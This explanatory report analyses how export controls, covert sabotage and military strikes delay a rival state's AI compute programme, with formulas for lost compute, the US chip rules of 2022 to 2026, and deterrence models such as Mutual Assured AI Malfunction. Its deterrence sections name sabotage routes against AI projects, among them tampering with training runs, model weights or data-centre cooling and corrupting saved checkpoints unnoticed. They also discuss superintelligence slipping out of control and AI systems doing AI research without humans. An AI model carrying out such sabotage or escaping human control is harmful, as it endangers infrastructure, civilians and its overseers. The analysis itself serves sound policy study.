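# Effects of sabotage, export controls and strikes on a rival state's AI compute programme

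## What can be denied or attacked, and how an effect would be recognised

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A state that wants to hold back a rival's AI can restrict these chips more easily than code or ideas, because they are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, and to the machines that make them, since October 2022. In 2026 data centres also came under open attack. Analysts disagree about whether such pressure slows a rival, changes what it does, or mainly makes it more determined.

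States have three instruments for attacking a rival's compute programme, which is everything the rival state and its firms do to obtain AI compute, from designing chips to finding electricity for them. An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on selling listed goods, software or services to a foreign buyer. Sabotage is covert damage, through software, tampering or agents, that the attacker does not announce. A strike is an open physical attack with drones, missiles or aircraft.

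### The layers of a compute programme

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light proved more capable than US regulators had assumed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank history of the controls, describes how China's biggest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 without EUV. Lower numbers mean denser chips, and the US threshold was 14 to 16 nanometres. SMIC split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures, which is slow and wasteful. Hindustan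 Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once and so suits the matrix and vector multiplication at the core of AI. The processor is fed data by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit computing power of the best Nvidia chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Because memory has improved more slowly than processors, HBM is worth denying in its own right. A country that can make a decent processor but cannot get the memory will still have a poor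 AI chip. According to AI Frontiers, most of the HBM in Huawei's AI chips in mid-2025 had been bought or smuggled from abroad.

A data centre connects thousands of chips and needs cooling, a large and steady supply of electricity, and people who can build and run it. Export controls are less effective here than elsewhere, because a country can put up its own buildings and generate its own power. They do affect staff, however. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that US rules forbid Americans to support advanced Chinese chip plants. Strikes have their best targets where export controls are weak, because data centres and power stations are at fixed, known locations.

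The table shows what each instrument can reach. Its last two columns list what is physically possible, whether or not any state has done it.

| Layer | Export control | Sabotage | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Strong: advanced tools come from the US, the Netherlands and Japan | Corrupted software or spare parts | Wrecks the factory along with the machines |
| AI chips | Strong over new sales | Tampering before delivery | Destroys chips where they stand together |
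| HBM | Covers foreign memory since December 2024 | Tampering before delivery | Wrecks the memory plant |
| Data centres | Covers foreign sites that serve Chinese firms, since November 2026 | Malicious software, damage to cooling | Direct |
| Power | Outside the chip rules | Attacks on grid software or substations | Direct |
| Staff | Bars Americans from helping advanced chip plants | Recruitment or killing by agents | Kills or scatters people on site |

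### New supply and existing stock

An export control mostly stops new supply and leaves the rival with the chips it already has, so the shortfall in compute grows over time. A strike destroys existing stock at once, but the shortfall shrinks if the rival can keep buying. In an invented example, a country owns 100 units of compute and adds 50 a year. A control that halves its purchases leaves it with 125 units after one year instead of 150, a shortfall of 17%, and with 150 instead of 200 after two years, a shortfall of 25%. A strike that destroys 30 units costs it 30% immediately, but if it keeps buying at the old pace, the shortfall falls to 15% after two years. Combining the two measures harms the country more than either alone, because under tight controls it cannot easily replace what a strike destroys.

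In practice the line blurs. Buyers who see a ban coming stock up. Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, and by one estimate that Hindustan Times cites, Chinese chip plants now hold at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Export law can also reach back to goods already delivered. Lithography machines need maintenance, so a ban on servicing would wear down the installed stock. (A pseudonymous lithography veteran told the same paper that such a ban would probably push the machines into the hands of a Chinese toolmaker, which could take them apart and learn from them.)

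### The US controls, October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules. The current campaign began before those rules, when Washington started pressing the Netherlands in 2018. Since 2019 the Dutch have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers and exports of chip-making equipment, as the trade lawyers of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarised. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls, and in 2023 the Dutch added the best DUV machines.
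- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the 2022 rules, with effect from 17 November.
- December 2024: a further rule on chips and equipment brought HBM under control, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips for others. In the same month BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme in tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
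- March 2025: the administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.
- September 2025: BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule in November 2025 for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027.

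The United States then loosened its controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed licence applications for the chip under a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers, that the exports will not delay US orders, and that the buyer will screen remote users. An independent US laboratory must test samples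 from each shipment.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Their estimate assumes that the H200 is freely available, but BIS could still refuse any application, and Beijing limited imports to favour domestic processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason.

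The rules tightened again that same week. Chinese firms had been able to rent time on American chips in other countries, and a BIS rule in force from 19 November 2026 restricts this. Anyone who knowingly supplies covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TechCrunch converted the threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. That works out to about 16,000 TPP per H200, well below the January ceiling. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion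 Rule. Chips already running in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

In early December 2026 Congress had not yet decided on the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend the equipment controls to most remaining DUV machines and to servicing. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Washington would have 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions, and would then have to impose its own restrictions on equipment from those that had not. The Dutch government is lobbying to keep the bill out of the annual US defence legislation, which almost always passes.

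The coverage of the export controls has widened, narrowed and widened again, and for much of 2025 and 2026 the actual flow of chips did not match the written rule. The controls' effect therefore can't be read off a chart as if they were one constant policy.

### Delay, changed strategy, strengthened resolve

Delay is the extra time a programme needs to reach a given level, compared with what it would have needed without the measure. It would show up as a later date for a fixed milestone, such as a working factory, a number of installed chips or a model's score on a test. Disruption is weaker evidence, because a programme can be disrupted and still reach its milestones on time. CSIS found, for example, that the first rounds of controls caused price spikes and job cuts in China's chip industry, but neither is enough to show a delay.

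How long a delay lasts depends on substitution, the replacement of a denied product with a domestic or third-country one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple model of this for withheld AI models. An actor with several independent routes to a substitute waits only as long as the quickest route takes. If each route succeeds at a constant average rate, the rates add up. For example, three routes with an invented success rate of 0.5 a year each give an expected wait of eight months (1 ÷ 1.5 years). Closing one route raises the wait to twelve months and closing a second raises it to twenty-four, so most of the added delay comes from closing the last routes. This analysis fits chips only loosely, because one stolen copy of an AI model is enough, whereas a buyer needs many chips, but the reasoning also applies to a buyer who can manufacture, smuggle or rent them.

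A rival may change its strategy by building its own equipment, spreading its data centres over many sites, writing more efficient software, or negotiating. A dated decision that departs from earlier plans is good evidence of such a change. Few of these changes are what the attacker wanted. For example, the broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, which no American official set out to achieve.

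Resolve is the willingness of a government and its public to accept losses in order to continue. It is the hardest of the three to observe, because determination is easy to declare. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. He had reason to sound confident in front of his head of state, and the article also quotes an expert who calls the date "not credible" for leading-edge chips. Better evidence would be spending that holds up as costs rise, or a refusal to buy foreign chips that are on offer. Beijing's limits on the H200 look like such a refusal, though they could equally be ordinary protection for Huawei.

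One measure can produce all three outcomes, because each works through a different channel. Fewer chips mean slower work. Scarcity also rewards engineers who use chips more efficiently, and it gives domestic suppliers a captive market. A government newly aware of its dependence may decide to pay whatever independence costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources, but argues that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model through better memory management and synthetic data. AI Frontiers suggests, on evidence it calls weak, that the controls may have persuaded state-owned firms to buy AI chips for political reasons and then leave them idle, which would show resolve but add little capability.

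The outcomes also arrive at different times. A control might delay a rival by two years now and give it an independent industry in ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the AI that matters arrives, and the International Center for Law & Economics thinks the whole case for the controls depends on that timing.

### The missing counterfactual, and selection

Every claim that a measure caused a delay compares what happened with what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe. In AI Frontiers' counterfactual for SMIC, the company would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 without Dutch and American intervention, and would probably have bought many more. Beijing would then have put in more public money, and SMIC would likely have outgrown Samsung and Intel to become second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced AI chips. Western firms would have invested less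 because they expected lower profits.

The first step is solid, because there was a sale to block. Each later step adds a guess about state budgets, how boldly competitors would have acted, or whether SMIC could have mastered a machine that only a handful of companies operate. Anyone who doubts a middle step will estimate a much shorter delay. Simple before-and-after comparisons avoid these guesses but rest on the unstated assumption that nothing else would have changed. Some of the rise in Chinese toolmakers' market share would surely have happened anyway.

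Selection biases comparisons between countries. States attack programmes that already worry them, and those tend to be fast, well-funded and determined. If attacked programmes later show more progress and resolve than others, the reason may predate the attack. The bias can also run the other way, since attackers prefer targets they can reach, and a fragile programme might have stalled without an attack. China had sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors for decades before 2022, so its effort since then cannot all be a reaction to that year's export controls. Comparisons within one country over time have the same problem. BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, weeks after the Huawei phone appeared. If Washington tightens controls whenever China advances, strict controls and Chinese progress will rise together whether or not the controls work.

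Comparing parts of a single programme avoids some of this. China could buy the tools for older types of chip more or less freely, and it now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. The controls do restrict the tools for making AI chips, and AI Frontiers judged China a marginal producer of those chips in mid-2025. The government, decade and ambitions are the same in both cases, so the contrast is fairly persuasive evidence that the equipment controls caused delay. It still overstates their effect by an unknown amount, because AI chips are harder to make even with every tool available.

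## Calculation: how long a loss of compute would delay a programme

Real stocks of AI compute grow exponentially, rather than by a fixed 50 units a year as in the invented example, so a real programme would recover faster from a single loss. How much faster depends on the growth rate, and published rates differ because they measure different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was also growing 2.5-fold a year in November 2026, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to both the dashboard and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that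 the world's total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips, partly because developers have lengthened each run. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit the trend reaches around 2027. The stock's slower growth rates are therefore a safer guide to how long a loss of chips would delay a programme.

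### A single loss

Let C be the stock on the day of a strike and g its continuous growth rate, so that without the strike the stock after t years would be C·e^(gt). The natural logarithm turns a yearly multiple into g: growth of 2.5 times a year means g = ln 2.5 = 0.916. The strike destroys a fraction f and leaves (1 − f)·C. If the remainder grows at the old rate, it is back at C after a time d for which (1 − f)·e^(gd) = 1. Solving for d gives the delay:

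d = −ln(1 − f) / g

The time since the strike does not appear in the formula, so the programme stays permanently d years behind its old path. When f is one half, d is the doubling time.

| Share of stock destroyed | Delay at 2.5-fold growth a year | At threefold | At fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |
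| 75% | 18 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 25 months | 17 months |

Destroying half the chips of a programme whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year therefore delays it by nine months. The delay is shorter when growth is faster. If the programme's training runs grow fivefold a year and the strike halves their size, it reaches a run of any given size five months late.

The delay depends even more on what counts as "the programme" than on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 two data centres in Memphis held computing power equal to about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips, out of the 600,000 to 700,000 available to the American developer xAI. Without them, xAI would have lost about 80 to 90% of its compute, which would take 17 to 27 months to replace at threefold annual growth. The same two sites held only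 about 3% of the world's working AI compute, which would take under two weeks to replace at that rate. The delay to a national programme falls between these figures, depending on how widely its compute is spread across sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that companies that run short of power will split a training run among several locations, which would also reduce how much one strike can destroy.

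### When deliveries continue

The formula assumes that the surviving stock keeps growing at the old percentage rate. If half the stock survives, this means every later delivery is also half of what it would have been. That is plausible if the strike hit the chip factories, or if the programme buys new chips with revenue from its existing ones, but implausible if the chips come from factories abroad that are still filling the same orders.

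In that second case, the programme is missing a fixed quantity of compute, f·C, while its planned stock keeps growing. The relative loss after t years is f·e^(−gt), and the programme runs behind its old path by −ln(1 − f·e^(−gt)) / g years. If it loses half its stock and growth is again 2.5 times a year, it starts nine months behind, as before. After one year it has 20% less compute than on its old path and is 2.9 months behind. After two years it has 8% less and is about one month behind. With fivefold annual growth, the lag falls to 0.8 months after one year.

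If a country's stock of compute triples every year, two-thirds of it is always less than a year old. Today's chips therefore soon become a small part of the total, whether or not an attack destroys them.

The result depends much more on which of these two cases applies than on uncertainty about growth, because whether deliveries continue determines whether there is any lasting delay. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year for growth in training compute. Across that range, the delay from losing half the compute varies only from 6.0 to 4.6 months.

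### How long replacement takes

Both cases assume that deliveries resume at once. If the whole programme instead adds nothing for w years and then grows at its old rate, the delay is w years longer: d = w − ln(1 − f) / g. At 2.5-fold annual growth, losing half the compute delays the programme by 15 months if the halt lasts six months, and by 33 months if it lasts two years.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* collects estimates of how long each part of a programme takes to obtain:

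- Chips: about half a year for an order in the tens of thousands. Installation comes on top. The cloud company CoreWeave needed around three months for it in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.
- A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips: typically one to two years, though xAI finished its first Memphis site in 122 days.
- A large power plant: two to three years, at the low end of a historical range of two to six.
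- More capacity at an existing chip factory: about two years, of which 12 to 18 months go on waiting for ASML's equipment.
- A new advanced chip factory: four to five years, including permits.

For the largest sites, those that draw a gigawatt of power, Epoch AI's dashboard now puts construction at 2.1 years.

These schedules are for willing buyers in peacetime. A country at war or under export controls would probably wait longer. But repairing a damaged hall may take much less time than building a new one, and the data-centre strikes of 2026 are better evidence of repair times than any construction schedule.

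A shortage of electrical equipment could delay a site that already has its chips. Large power transformers lower the grid's high voltage to one that a site can use, and manufacturers build them largely to order, so a country without spares might have finished halls and processors sitting idle. The delay does less long-term damage than its length suggests, because chips that arrive in the meantime go into storage and all start work when the power returns.

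Replacement chips also get cheaper over time. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Two years after a strike, the programme could replace the lost computing power for about 45% of its original price, provided someone will sell it current-generation chips.

### A ban that slows growth

An export control that lowers the exponential growth rate of compute from g to g′ causes a delay that grows without limit. After T years the programme is T·(1 − g′/g) years behind its old path. Suppose a ban cuts growth from threefold to twofold a year. After three years the programme has 8 times its original compute instead of 27 times. It would have reached 8 times after 1.9 years on the old path, so it is 1.1 years behind. After five years it is 1.8 years behind.

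The delay is even longer when measured by how late the programme reaches a given amount of compute. It reaches 27 times its original compute after 4.75 years instead of three, a delay of 1.75 years. Both figures are correct, so anyone quoting a delay from a ban should say which one they mean. To set the programme back as far as the ban does after three years, an attacker would have to destroy 70% of the compute it would otherwise own by then and keep it from catching up afterwards.

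Forecasts of AI ability show the same asymmetry. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. Halving the time horizon once would delay agents that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling its doubling time would delay them by 4.8 years.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that, without the ban, growth would have stayed at threefold for as long as the ban lasts. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI expects every tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to the time between planning and use, because developers eventually have to build power plants and chip factories. It estimates that the trend in OpenAI's spending would produce a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay this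 to around 2035. If growth would have fallen to twofold even without the ban, the ban adds nothing to the lag from that point on.

A general slowdown would make strikes more effective, however. At 1.5-fold growth a year, losing half the stock costs 20 months instead of nine.

### Whether better algorithms make up for missing chips

Better algorithms allow a programme to train an equally good model with fewer operations, so capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year.

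Newer estimates of the rate are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests, and finds a rate above earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5 times a year, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37, so the rate is still poorly known.

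If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of how many chips a programme has, their growth rate adds to g. Losing half of a stock that grows 2.5 times a year then sets capability back by 4.1 months instead of 9.1, and the three-year ban leaves the programme 6.6 months behind instead of 13.

But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth also halves the time horizon's growth. Algorithmic progress therefore doesn't offset any of the slowdown in compute, and the ban's lag returns to 13 months. Whitfill and colleagues roughly calculate that,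 with research staff added as a separate input, halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive. The slope across these models implies that halving training compute, with the algorithms unchanged, shortens the tasks a model can manage by about 27%. When they applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts, in which spending slows after 2028, the projected arrival of agents able to do month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

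Other evidence also links algorithmic gains to scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed or replaced individual improvements in small language models to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. The largest gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer that current language models use, and that gain grew with the size of the run, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. They extrapolate that two such scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain up to 2023. A programme limited to small runs would therefore get much less out of the same ideas. However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, far fewer than current models have, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

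Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues, by contrast, that once AI systems do AI research themselves, progress in algorithms could well accelerate without additional hardware. In that case, a rival short of chips might close the gap through software alone. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this possibility by assumption.

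For a strike, treating algorithmic progress as independent of compute seems roughly right, since bombs do not erase what researchers have already learned, and the lost compute is restored before many experiments are missed. A ban that lasts for years gives the shortage of experiments time to slow algorithmic progress. Even then, a country behind the frontier can copy published methods without running the experiments behind them. The three-year ban probably delays such a country's capability by between 7 and 13 months.

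### Moving chips to training, and saving the work

Developers use much of their compute to run finished models for customers, and they can shift some of it to training. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100 chips, with 40 for training and 60 for customers. If it loses 50 chips, it can keep 40 on training and serve customers with the remaining ten. Its next model would still arrive on time, but its revenue would fall sharply. Software improvements would soon restore some of the lost capacity to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which compute grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of service needed a little over half the compute.

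The same shift can hide the effect of a ban. If total compute doubles each year instead of tripling, this developer can still triple its training compute each year by giving training a larger share, but after 2.3 years training will be using every chip. Epoch AI's lead-time study estimated that the leading American developers could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for one to two years in this way. Test scores may therefore stay on trend for the first two years of an effective ban, and observers could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

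A determined enough government could also make up for lost compute by requisitioning chips that companies use for other things. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to a study by Epoch AI. Much of the rest was presumably used to recommend videos, generate images or run other companies' models.

An attack in the middle of a training run need not destroy the work already done, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the half-trained model from which training can resume. Suppose a six-month run loses half its chips at the midpoint and gets no replacements. If a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, the remaining three months of work take six at half speed, so the run finishes three months late. If the only checkpoints were destroyed with the chips, the developer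 has to start again and finishes nine months late. Covert sabotage could do more damage than a bomb, because corruption that goes unnoticed also spoils every later checkpoint. The developer then has to resume from the last clean checkpoint, which it may not be able to identify.

### What the state does next

The results so far take the growth rate after the attack as given, but a government largely chooses that rate through its budget. Suppose a programme growing 2.5 times a year loses half its stock, and the government responds by spending enough to raise growth to threefold a year. The programme returns to its old path after 3.8 years and is ahead of it from then on. If the attack instead deters investors and suppliers, and growth drops to twofold, the programme is 18 months behind its old path after three years and still falling further behind.

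A ban leaves more time for such a reaction. Suppose imports would have allowed compute to grow threefold a year, but a ban holds growth to twofold for five years. If a new domestic industry then raises growth to fourfold, the programme overtakes the path it would have followed with imports about twelve years after the ban began. If the industry only reaches threefold, the programme is permanently 1.8 years behind. The formulas do not predict which rate a government will be willing to pay for.

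## Strategic theory: when threats and attacks should change a rival's choices

How much a government will pay to rebuild after an attack depends partly on what it expects its rival to do next. Theories of coercion, the use of threats or harm to change another state's choices, deal with such decisions. Deterrence is coercion meant to prevent an action. The most debated application to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, introduced it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

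### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of it could dominate all others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons, while losing control of it could endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer that rivals would disable a project to build superintelligence rather than wait for either outcome. A state that foresees this has less reason to begin such a project.

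They describe five levels of action, in rising order of severity:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training runs, model weights or chip factories, much as the Stuxnet software secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary.
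5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The scheme works only if each state can see what the other is building and can disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets the same condition for any peace based on threats of sabotage. Both sides also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and they want states not to harden their projects against sabotage.

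### Restraint as an inequality

Let G be what a state expects to gain by racing for superintelligence rather than holding back, if nobody interferes. Let d be the chance that its rival detects the race, a the chance that the rival then attacks, and L the loss from an attack, compared with racing undisturbed. L includes the prize that the attack takes away as well as the physical damage. A state that simply weighs expected gains and losses will hold back if

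d × a × L > G

Suppose the expected gain is 100 units, and an attack would eliminate it and destroy data centres worth another 30, so L is 130. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | d | a | L | Expected loss, against a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 130 | 52 |
| Detection becomes certain | 1 | 0.5 | 130 | 65 |
| Attack after detection becomes certain | 0.8 | 1 | 130 | 104 |
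| Both certain, but the attack only delays the programme | 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The chance of attack is the weakest term in this example. Making an attack certain would be just enough to stop the state from racing, but perfect detection alone would not be enough. If the chance of attack stayed at one half, the loss would have to reach 250 to deter the state, or 150 units of damage on top of the lost prize.

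In the last row the state rebuilds and still collects 40% of the prize, so it loses only 60 plus the 30 in damage. Because L is smaller than G, no threat of this kind can deter it, even if the attack is certain. This case is realistic because, under the formulas for lost compute, destroying half the chips of a fast-growing programme only delays it by about nine months.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the RAND Corporation, raised a closely related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They wrote that halting a programme would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". In the notation above, L then equals G. Even if an attack is certain, the racing state ends up no worse off than if it had held back, so it may as well try. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a country that refrains from launching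 its missiles loses far less than one whose cities are destroyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threats are useful even against a state determined to race. It would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research, it might choose less provocative methods, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. Spending on protection could plausibly slow the rival, but a rival that continues more slowly has not been deterred in the sense the proposal promised. Such spending also reveals little about intentions, because a state that merely feared sabotage would do the same.

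Fear of an uncontrollable AI might seem to lower the gain from racing and so make restraint easier. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why it may not. In his model two states compete to deploy a transformative AI worth V. Deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

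- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

Deploying first rather than second changes a state's expected payoff by πV − I, where π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the benefit of deploying first if it is, and I is the cost of deploying first. The loss from a catastrophe, D, drops out because an unsafe AI harms both states, whichever one deploys it. If π is 50% and I is 10, deploying first is better when V exceeds 20, whether D is 100 or 1,000. In a nuclear standoff, the state that waits avoids the catastrophe, so D still affects the choice. With the same numbers, V must exceed 120 if D is 100 and 1,020 if D is 1,000, so greater danger produces more caution.

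Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this state does not. If one side's restraint made the other's more likely, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan also finds that a large enough penalty can restore restraint if it falls only on the state that deploys. Sabotage would be such a penalty, which is the best argument that it might deter a state when a shared danger does not.

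### Whether rivals could see enough

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either the United States or China could watch the other closely enough for deterrence to work. Satellite images can reveal data centres but not better algorithms. For example, the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work may also be spread over many laboratories, and progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. The spying itself may look like an attempt to steal the technology.

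Arnold notes that a state might miss a real bid for dominance or mistake a harmless project for one. For example, chips stockpiled for a national cloud service might look like preparation for a giant training run. If each side fears the other's mistakes, both have a reason to attack first.

False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because they make restraint dangerous. In the row of the table where attack is certain, a state that races expects to lose 104. If a state that holds back still has a 20% chance of being attacked by mistake and losing its data centres, worth 30, it expects to lose 6. The threat then makes racing only 98 worse than restraint, which is less than the gain of 100 from racing.

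Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that deterrence would give governments a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. This disagreement about how fast AI could improve itself matters a great deal, because a threat to interrupt the process is nearly worthless if it takes only a few days.

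*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) presents a formal model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly advances, the other punishes it by resuming the race. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each side, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds, but exposure leaves it 2.2 worse off than success would. Deterring it requires about a 32% chance of timely detection (0.7 divided by 2.2).

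This is the restraint inequality when the response is certain to follow. The response is believable because the cheated country does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), whereas a state that threatens a missile strike may not do better by carrying it out. A state that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, because the threshold is only high enough to make cheating unattractive on average.

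The deterrent also weakens over time. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the time a secret programme needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring that would catch 32% of cheats in time at the start would catch about 17% after two years. The countries could pay for more monitoring, but at Gan's assumed prices the cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the price extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, without evidence about what governments value, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates.

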